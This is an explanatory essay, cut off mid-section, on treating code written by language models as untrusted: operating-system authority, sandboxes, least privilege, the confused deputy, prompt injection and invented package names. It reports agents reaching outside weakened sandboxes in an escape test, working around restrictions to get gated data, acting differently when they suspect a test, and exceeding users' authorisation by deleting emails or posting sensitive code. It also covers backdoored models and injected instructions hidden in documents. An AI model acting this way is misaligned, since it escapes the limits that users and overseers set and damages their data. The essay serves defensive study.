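# Treating code written by a language model as untrusted: isolation, limited authority and records of origin

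## What does it mean for an operating system to trust a program?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs on request. People who run these programs on a laptop usually do so under their own user account, and most desktop operating systems then let the program do almost anything the user could do, such as open their documents, delete them or send them to a stranger. Security engineers treat a program they cannot vouch for as untrusted code, meaning that the system does not rely on the code's behaviour and must be able to withstand whatever it does. They run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits from outside what the program can read, change and contact. These ideas date largely from the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one computer and ran programs that others had written.

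### How the system decides what a program may do

When someone starts a program, the operating system creates a process, a running instance of the program with its own share of memory. The process cannot reach the disk or the network by itself. It has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks every program's requests. Each request is called a system call, such as one to open a file or connect to a website.

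The processor enforces this division. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version, in which the processor holds a single "privileged state bit". While the bit is off, the hardware checks every memory reference and keeps the running program inside its own range of addresses, and so out of the memory of other programs and the supervisor. Only the supervisor, now called the kernel, runs with the bit on. A user program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point, so the program cannot control what runs next.

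On Linux, every process carries numbers that identify a user and the groups that user belongs to, as the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page explains. When a process asks to use a file, the kernel compares these numbers with the file's permissions, which record who may read, change or run it. A process that starts another process passes on copies of its numbers. (Programs with a "set-user-ID" mark are an exception, because they take on the rights of the account that owns the program file.) A script that Alice starts therefore runs with her user number, and none of the numbers identifies who wrote it. The permission check has the same result whether Alice typed the script herself, copied it from a forum or had a model write it.

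In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace this coarseness to the access control list, which records who may use each file. Someone has to keep the names on these lists up to date, which is practical only if the names rarely change. Running programs start and stop too often to be listed, so the lists name principals, the people or accounts on whose behalf programs act. As a result, the system treats all of one person's programs alike.

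That suited the machines of the time. Saltzer and Schroeder give "multiple use" as their key concern, meaning that several people share one computer and each has files the others should not see. A laptop with one owner is different. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that separate accounts do form a security boundary, but that in practice people do all their work under one account. Desktop systems have added some checks per program, such as asking the user before a program may record the screen. Android goes much further and assigns each application its own user number, so the check that used to separate people now separates apps. The account-wide default on desktops is a design choice that the kernel does not require.

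A program's authority is everything it can do to files, devices, networks and other programs. Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. When a program opens a file on Unix, it names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The program therefore gets ambient authority from its account, whether or not its task needs it.

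### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers use "trusted" to describe a component's position in a system, not to praise it as in everyday speech. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, adopts the US National Security Agency's definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is "trusted but not trustworthy". Rosenblum's Stanford lecture *Trust and Operating Systems* treats over-trust as a fault in whoever does the trusting, and untrustworthiness as a fault in the person or technology they rely on.

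By the agency's definition, an operating system can trust a program even if nobody has considered whether it is trustworthy. If Alice's script misbehaves, it can't damage the kernel or the files of other accounts on the machine, because the kernel checks every request that would touch them. The script is therefore untrusted with respect to the kernel and those files. Alice's own files have no such protection, so their safety depends on the script behaving well. That makes it a trusted program with respect to her files, even if she has never looked at the code.

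Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls this middle position "benign". In the glossary, trusted components enforce the rules on others. Benign components enforce nothing but hold sensitive permissions, and one assumes that any violations they commit are accidental. Untrusted components have an unknown or suspicious origin, and a designer must treat them as deliberately malicious. Desktop systems in effect class everything the user starts as benign. Shirey also records two meanings of "untrusted process" that are easy to confuse. In the first, nobody has evaluated the program, so one must assume that it might try to get round the rules. In the second, the program cannot affect the security of the system however it behaves, for instance because a kernel confines it. Code fresh from a model is untrusted in the first sense, and it takes a sandbox to make it untrusted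 in the second.

A sandbox protects the user only if its trusted computing base works correctly. This base is all the hardware and software that the protection depends on. It always includes the kernel, and the Linux kernel has more than eight million lines of code, according to Rosenblum's slides. Rosenblum describes trust "by substitution", in which people rely on something because they have a backup, as trapeze artists rely on each other partly because there is a net. A user who runs a script in a sandbox is trusting the script in this way, so the sandbox must itself deserve trust. This approach makes sense when the sandbox is smaller or better tested than the code inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use does not reveal unwanted ways in.

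Relying instead on training the model never to write harmful code puts the model itself in the trusted computing base. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) object that a model, unlike the rest of the base, is not deterministic. If a guard correctly refuses 99 times in 100, to use their illustrative figure, an attacker can look for the remaining case. Training may still make harmful code much rarer, but the probability of such code varies with the input, and training cannot limit the damage when the model does write it.

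### Least privilege, confinement and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from deliberate attacks. It also shortens the investigation when a privilege is misused, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

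Two companion principles help show where desktop systems fall short. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. An ordinary kernel does check each attempt to open a file, but it lets the program open any file the user may open. Fail-safe defaults require the designer to start from no access and list what to permit. A mistake in such a list usually stops the program from working, so somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets the program through and may go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, to which designers may find good exceptions. Miller and colleagues argue that access control lists make least privilege hard to follow, because a system cannot give one running program part of its user's authority unless it can tell that program apart from the user's others. Mechanisms such as chroot and containers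 are attempts to limit what a process can reach within such systems.

Limiting what a program can open does not control what it does with the data it was meant to have. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who hands data to a borrowed program, the service. The service may pass the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign, whereas a service that does its job badly at least gives the customer wrong results to point to. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks. Lampson lists ways around a naive barrier. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, send a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It can also open and close files in a pattern that another program watches, or signal by slowing the machine down and speeding it up again. Lampson calls a path like the last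 one a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all.

Total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would stop all of this. Lampson rejects it as impractical because it forbids even requests to the supervisor. The workable rule is that a confined program may call another only if that other program is also confined or is trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. For the covert channels, Lampson suggests that a customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for limiting how much they can carry, since closing them entirely may be impractical. In the note, confinement is a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. This matters for code from a model because confinement works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the code.

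A program written without ill intent can also do harm. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

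Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user but had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The term "confused deputy" now refers to a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name, for example, protects that file but leaves other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names one resource and also grants its use. Hardy also observes that anyone who runs a program yields their authority to it, which makes Trojan horses possible.

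Language models have a version of the confused deputy problem that is harder to fix. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. That fix isn't available for a model, because it receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the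 model can do.

### A program to keep and a command to run at once

A model's code reaches the kernel in two ways. In one, a user asks for a program, saves it and runs it, perhaps every month for a year. The program's text doesn't change between runs, so the user can read it, test it or show it to a colleague, and choose one set of permissions to fit it. The model is usually not involved when the program runs.

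In the other, the user works with a coding agent, a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. The agent writes a command, runs it, reads the result and writes the next, often dozens of times for one request. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why the usual way of setting permissions does not work here. The developer of a phone app declares what the app needs, and others can analyse the code to check. An agent's task is defined only by a request in ordinary language, which may change halfway through, so there is no developer to declare what it needs and no fixed program to analyse. An agent asked to comment on one entry in a project's list of issues needs to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of that entry, the agent needs only to read, and by then it may have taken in text from strangers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the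 Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) likewise argues that permissions should follow from the task, so that being asked to fix a failing test does not give an agent the power to alter the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software.

Agents commonly start with far more authority than that. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) audits the source code of agents that people install on their own machines, and describes programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every internal component has the same privileges, so nothing inside the agent stops a fault in one component from affecting the others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) connects this to prompt injection. The user's request, file contents and tool output all reach one model that cannot tell them apart, and the model's output runs with the user's authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes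 limit that authority only at the point where the agent acts on the machine. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) notes that plain mistakes can also redirect an agent's authority, even with no attacker involved.

### The invoice script

Suppose a user keeps a year's invoices in one folder, some of them in foreign currencies, and asks a model for a script that reads the invoices, fetches exchange rates from one website and writes the converted totals to one spreadsheet. The task needs very little access. It is harder to list what the user's account allows, because few people know everything their account can reach. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents under restrictions, lists the credentials that an untrusted agent might try to read on a developer's machine, and the table below draws on that list.

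| | What the task needs | What the user's account typically allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The invoices in one folder | Every document, photograph and saved message the user can open |
| Writing | One spreadsheet | Changing or deleting any of the user's files, including the invoices and the settings that start programs at login |
| Credentials | None | Keys for logging in to other machines, passwords for cloud services, tokens for publishing software (*Aegis OS*) |
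| Network | One website, for exchange rates | Any address the computer can reach, for sending as well as receiving |
| Other programs | Whatever runs the script | Starting any program the user can start, and stopping those already running |

Alpert complains that there is no good way to give an AI system access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and a few files of keys. This is a list of exclusions, the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and it fails if the user forgets an item. For the invoice script, it is easy to list the permissions instead: read one folder, write one file and contact one website.

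Even that short list does not solve Lampson's problem. The script must read the invoices and contact a website, so its request for exchange rates could include a customer's name or an amount. Still, leaking some invoices to one known site is a much smaller loss than everything in the right-hand column.

The risk changes if the user asks a coding agent to produce the spreadsheet directly instead of using a script. Invoices come from other people, and one could contain a hidden instruction. A finished script treats the invoice text as data, so unless the script has a bug, the instruction can only spoil a cell. But an agent reads the instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request, and may follow it when writing its next command.

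## What can go wrong when a language model writes the code?

Code written by a language model can be harmful or vulnerable. Harmful code does damage when it runs, for instance by deleting a folder or sending a password to a stranger. Vulnerable code does its job but contains a flaw that lets somebody else do damage later. A sandbox limits the damage from harmful code, since a program can't delete a file it can't reach. It only partly limits the damage from vulnerable code, because an attacker who takes over a program gets everything the program is allowed to access, which may include the data the attacker wants to steal.

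Either kind can have several causes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and outside attacks. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) lists subtle bugs, poisoned models, badly chosen training data and prompt injection. The table leaves out deliberate misuse and applies the remaining causes to the invoice script.

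| Cause | What could happen | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The script saves its totals over the original invoices | Harmful |
| Invented package name | The script installs a package that an attacker has published under a name the model made up | Harmful |
| Security flaw in working code | A specially made invoice takes control of the script | Vulnerable |
| Prompt injection during writing | An agent reads hidden text in an invoice and adds a line that sends the folder away | Either |
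| Compromised supplier or training data | The model adds a hidden way in, or copies an old flaw | Either |
| Harmful steps nobody asked for | An agent can't reach the exchange-rate site and uses a password it has found to get round the block | Harmful |

A limit on the environment works the same way whatever causes the problem. Anthropic argues that credentials cannot leak from a sandbox if they were never in it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Training and code review, by contrast, must address each cause separately.

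### Honest mistakes

Code written by a language model can do harm even when no attacker is involved. A script that mixes up two folders can delete the wrong one, and a loop with no exit can run until the machine stops responding. Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 tests of what a sandbox would let harmful code do, including filling the disk, deleting critical files and shutting the system down. The tests don't measure how often models write such code. Rabin and colleagues also report anecdotally that researchers run generated code directly on their own laptops with few or no protections.

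Researchers have measured the rates of some milder mistakes. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) gave 14 models 2,000 electricity-grid simulation tasks. Many first attempts failed because the models called functions that do not exist or misused the parameters of real ones. Such errors usually stop the program, so the user notices them. Engineers also reviewed programs that had produced the right number. Only 66% of these programs carried out the requested analysis when the models had repaired their code from error messages alone, compared with 88% when the models also got the relevant documentation.

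A sandbox can't catch a mistake such as an invoice script applying last year's exchange rates, because the script reads and writes only where it is allowed to. Runaway programs are easier to contain, since limits on time and memory stop them, but recent models still produce them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by the model Qwen3.8-Max. Most of the problems were deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and code that becomes extremely slow on certain inputs.

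### Package names that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command installs a package, and anyone with an email address can publish one. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and trying to install one usually fails. But an attacker can learn which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them. The next person who follows a model's recommendation to use that package will then install the malicious code. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

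In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov checked the package names in the 199,840 answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. Every model had a higher rate of invented packages in Python than in JavaScript.

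The equivalent 2024 study found rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The one open model in Churilov's group, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, but the best model of 2026 only matched the best of 2024. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures may be too high. Churilov had to lower the first published figures by about a fifth, largely because they counted correct names for parts of real packages as invented, and the older study used similar methods. Small models that people run on their own machines may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 21.7% of 823 package names from such models as suspect. About half of those, or roughly 11% of the total, were not on PyPI.

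A package name invented by a model is harmless until somebody registers it. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and that at least one of the new packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had earlier removed as malware. The risk in any one installation is small, but registering a name is free, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so one malicious package could reach customers of several companies.

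A person may look up a package before installing it, but a coding agent may install one without checking. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that an agent that installs packages automatically may run an attacker's code in its own environment. Checking that the package exists does not help once an attacker has published it. A sandbox with no credentials and little network access leaves a malicious package little to steal, but if the user later runs the program elsewhere, the package comes with it.

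### Flaws in code that works

Wu, Ge and colleagues measured security flaws using 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software. They removed the affected code and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three scales for each vulnerability (a single function, a whole file and a large part of the project), which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

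Six leading models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this second measure. A user who accepted a program because it worked would usually have accepted a vulnerability too. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote a feature for importing archives, wrote its own checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a tool that lets a file's author choose which kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the safe version of the same tool.

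The researchers looked for difficult cases, and every task hid a mistake that programmers had already made, so these percentages do not measure the chance that an ordinary script has a flaw. Some of the researchers also work for the company behind Qwen, one of the tested models, although Qwen ranked in the middle. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

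Studies with other designs report very different rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the results on average, and in 87% of those that involved integer arithmetic. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower rate from a survey by Schreiber and Tippe, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that people had attributed to AI tools. Python was the worst language. The survey covers published code, much of which presumably gave little opportunity for a security flaw, and its rate excludes flaws that its method could not detect.

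The older figures vary just as widely. A 2021 study found about 40% of security-relevant completions vulnerable, and *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) cites results ranging from about 27% for GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to at least 62% for C programs. These figures show that flaws remain common in code where security matters, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether models have improved.

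How much a sandbox helps depends on the flaw. Across the six models, Wu, Ge and colleagues found secure, working code in 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, where a program may read or write outside the memory set aside for some data. Attackers often use such flaws to run their own code inside the program, and a sandbox restricts that code like any other. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server contact an address the outsider chooses. Egress control, meaning rules on which addresses a program may contact, blocks some of these requests. The figure was 0.7%, the lowest of the three, for information exposure, in which a program reveals data to people who should not see it. A sandbox does very little against this flaw, because the program is allowed to read the data and to respond to the people who receive it.

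### Prompt injection and compromised models

An attacker can also use prompt injection to influence the code while the model is writing it. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The second figure matters more for an agent that constantly reads web pages and strangers' files.

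An agent that obeys an injected instruction while running commands does the damage at once, within the limits on those commands. But if the agent is writing a program to keep, the instruction can become a line in that program and run whenever the program runs, long after the agent has closed the document that contained it. Anthropic describes a similar problem with the notes and memory files that agents keep between sessions, since an injection stored there comes back each time the agent starts.

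In other cases the model itself is the problem. An April 2026 post on the programming blog ploeh imagines a hostile state that sets up a coding service behind a shell company and sells it below cost. The service could copy its customers' code and add backdoors to the code it writes for them. Customers could not find this out by inspecting the model, because nobody can review its billions of numbers the way they would review a program. The post suggests that spyware is more likely to be in the ordinary software around the model, because training is too unpredictable for an adversary to build in malicious behaviour. That seems too optimistic, since Rabin and colleagues cite research on poisoned models that subtly change the code they write to benefit whoever trained them. Neither source gives a rate for such sabotage in models that people use.

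Deliberate sabotage would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. When most solutions to a security-sensitive task contain a flaw anyway, one more flaw isn't evidence of intent, and a missing check may be all an attacker needs to get in. Isolation, at least, doesn't depend on knowing whether a flaw was deliberate.

Training data can lead a model to write insecure code even if nobody has tampered with the data. In the failed attempts that the experts studied for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Sol occasionally made a strict check more lenient in the process.

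### Harmful steps nobody asked for

A model can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to study this. Anthropic gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes it had weakened on purpose, and left something outside that would help finish the job. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨亮, 2026), the test used 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and no task told the model to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside. Anthropic also switched off the safeguards its products normally have.

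Newer models misused what they found far less often. 杨亮 reports that Claude Mythos 5 used something from outside the sandbox without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) and the Claude 5.5 models. But the same newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Faisal (2026) also reports this range in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*.

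Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, so part of the problem may be unstated limits. The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of audits in which Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic has published little on whether this makes the model look safer than it is.

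The scenarios were designed to tempt models, so their rates should be far higher than those in daily work. In one of its reports, Anthropic found problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, all of them aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several real cases, including one kind in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Better models do not simply remove this risk, because they make fewer blunders but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

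### Compared with a human stranger

People have long run programs written by strangers, and the ploeh blog recommends treating models like "randos on the internet" who send in changes to a project. In some respects a model deserves less trust than these strangers, because it doesn't face the damaged reputation, lost account or possible lawsuit that a programmer risks by planting a backdoor. The company that sells the model does have a reputation to protect.

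A stranger's popular program has had other users, who may already have found its worst faults. Code from a model offers less of this reassurance. Steinder and Franke (2026) explain in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that the same input to an agent can lead to different behaviour each time. Two people who ask for an invoice script may therefore get two different programs, neither of which anyone has run before. If one program works well, that is only weak evidence that the other will.

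Language models tend to repeat the same mistakes even when the code they write varies. For example, all five models in Churilov's study invented some of the same package names. A careless programmer affects the users of a few programs, but a model's bad habit can appear in the work of everyone who uses it, and attackers can study that habit in advance by querying the same model. Models already write code on a large scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of new code at Google at about 50% by early 2026.

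Code written by a language model may also run without the safeguard of human review. A stranger's patch usually waits until someone has time to look at it, but an agent may run a command seconds after writing it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes vibe coding as a practice in which people judge a program by what it does and do not read it line by line.

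Other comparisons favour the model. Anthropic now runs its sandbox test on new Claude models before release, whereas an employer could not put a freelance programmer through 1,700 staged temptations before hiring them. The security benchmark had no human participants, and all 150 vulnerabilities came from software already in use, so it does not show that people write safer code. Models are also good at finding flaws. In an Anthropic test that Pogorelec describes, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities.

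Wu, Ge and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, and by about one point for the fourth. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 46.2%, so more than half of its solutions were still broken or insecure. Using a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes, since different models succeeded on different tasks. Without the reminder, at least one of the six models succeeded on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best model alone.

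## Does the user's request make the code trusted?

Code from a model differs from a stranger's program in one way that seems to count in its favour, which is that the user asked for it. Many people would conclude that the operating system should treat running it like anything else the user chooses to do. In steps, the argument is:

1. The user may do X with their own files.
2. The user asked for a program that does X.
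3. The program does X and nothing else.
4. So the program may run with the user's full authority.

For the invoice script, X means reading one folder, fetching exchange rates from one website and writing one spreadsheet. Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a program that does only X needs only the authority to do X. The rest of the user's authority matters only if the program does something else. The request therefore justifies letting the script read the invoices, but not the user's login keys. People grant full authority anyway because desktop systems do so by default and narrowing it takes effort. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the program is to do something other than X.

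### The case for yes

Operating systems already run a user's own scripts, and programs the user compiles from their own source code, with the user's rights. These programs also have bugs, and an untested clean-up script may delete a folder by mistake, but desktop systems don't require evidence of quality before running them. If the same person asks a model for the script and gets a better one, it seems arbitrary to restrict the better script.

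A supporter can add that a model is a tool, like a compiler. C programmers rely on a compiler to produce machine code, rarely read the result and run it with full authority. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* presents models as the next step up in abstraction. High-level languages freed programmers from writing in assembly, a notation close to the processor's own instructions, and models let them express their intent in ordinary language. The essay answers the complaint that a model's output varies by arguing that engineers have always worked with unreliable and unpredictable components.

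The user is also responsible for the result. If the script ruins the spreadsheet, the person who chose to run it bears the loss, and adults may take risks with their own property. A system that refused to run the script would put its designer's judgement above the owner's.

All of this supports the user's right to run the program more than it supports giving the program full authority. Saltzer and Schroeder meant least privilege to limit accidents in any program, so the comparison with hand-written scripts may only show that those scripts have too much authority as well. The comparison is also imperfect, because the user knows what a model-written script is meant to do but didn't choose its steps. People who write a script by hand are unlikely to accidentally add a step that uploads their keys.

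### What the words of a request cover

A request in ordinary language can usually be met by more than one program. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of asking for error handling in a function. That could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log, and a model may produce a different one each time.

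When a request concerns files, how an agent carries it out can determine whether the user can recover from a mistake. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) discusses the request "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Two agents could both follow this request, one by moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and the other by deleting it permanently.

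Pochampally asked three computer science students to label 156 short scenarios by whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the action the agent proposed, such as a review of the calendar when the agent proposed moving a meeting. At least two students would still have let the agent act in eight of the 12. The ten models that judged these scenarios were much stricter, and their rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the request no longer covered the action. Three students aren't a representative sample of users, but their answers suggest that people disagree about what the same request authorises.

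### Is a model like a compiler?

A compiler starts from source code in a formal language, whose rules fix what the statements mean. Trail of Bits points out that compilers translate a program faithfully without trying to prove it correct. If the compiled program deletes the wrong folder, the instruction to do so is almost certainly in the source, where the programmer can find it. But a user asking for an invoice script doesn't mention temporary files, extra packages or what to do when the website is down, so the model has to fill in those details. *I still care about the code* therefore calls models "inferrers" rather than compilers of natural language.

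Critics of the compiler analogy disagree about whether randomness is the problem. Trail of Bits stresses that running the same prompt twice will often produce different code. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that randomness isn't to blame for models' mistakes. In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, alpaylan blames the request, because many different programs can satisfy one prompt and the model must fill in what the prompt leaves out. This seems the better explanation, since a deterministic model could still produce the same wrong program every time.

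The gaps also make the result harder to check. Someone who doubts a compiler can compare the program's behaviour with the meaning of the source code. Generated code often has neither a formal specification nor an existing program known to be correct to compare it with. For such cases, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues propose a way to estimate how likely the code is to be wrong in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. A user could write a precise specification, which would make the model more like a compiler, but a specification usually describes the output a program should produce and seldom lists every file it must leave alone.

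Even compilers do not fully deserve the trust that the analogy assumes. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean. He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source and can carry any amount of extra material with it. He then turned to the C compiler, which is written in C, so an old version of the compiler builds each new one. Thompson added a new symbol to the compiler by stating its numeric value once in the source. He could then remove the value from the source, because the compiled compiler already contained it and would pass it on to the next version.

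Thompson then altered the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them. Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

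A user's honest request is no evidence about what a model might add to the code. The lecture describes a similar case, in which the login program's source code had no back door but the compiled program did.

People have known about this attack since 1984 and still run compiled programs every day, so a supporter of full authority may fairly object to demanding certainty from models. But people have better evidence about compilers. Thompson opened the lecture by suggesting that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, and a popular compiler has known maintainers and years of use on one well-defined job.

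Compilers also allow a technical check. A doctoral dissertation written after Thompson's lecture describes a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. An investigator builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the final build with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This works because the source has a fixed meaning and the compiler gives the same output every time. But if two models write different invoice scripts from the same request, an investigator can't tell from the difference alone whether either model added something harmful.

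### Authorisation, responsibility and assurance

The claim that a request makes code trusted combines three separate ideas. Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it. Responsibility is about who must answer for any harm. Assurance means having grounds, such as tests, a record of earlier use or a proof, to expect that the program will behave well.

The user authorises the invoice script to read the invoices by asking for it and running it. The user also accepts responsibility, at least for their own files, much as the Linux kernel project holds human contributors responsible for code that AI tools helped them write. People can create authorisation and responsibility by deciding to, but assurance depends on what the program will actually do, which doesn't change when someone agrees to take the blame for it.

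*I still care about the code* asks developers at what point they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines if they were on call for the application and would be phoned at night if it failed. The question works because responsibility gives people a reason to look for assurance. A developer who accepts that responsibility without looking at the change still knows no more about the code.

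Assurance can also exist without authorisation. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the example of a legal assistant program that drafts a correct contract clause but has no authority to send it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the law of agency, which requires someone acting for another person to stay within the scope that person granted, even if overstepping does no harm. In its example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Emily has lost nothing important, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself.

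*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) uses the term "authorization–execution gap" for a difference between what a person meant to authorise and what the agent did. Emily's request doesn't authorise the deletions, so making it doesn't mean she trusted the agent with them. Likewise, asking for a program doesn't authorise anything extra the program does, or give any assurance that it will do nothing extra.

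### How often agents exceed harmless requests

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there through the user's account. The researchers left the unauthorised action possible but made sure the agent could finish the task without it. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three agent programs.

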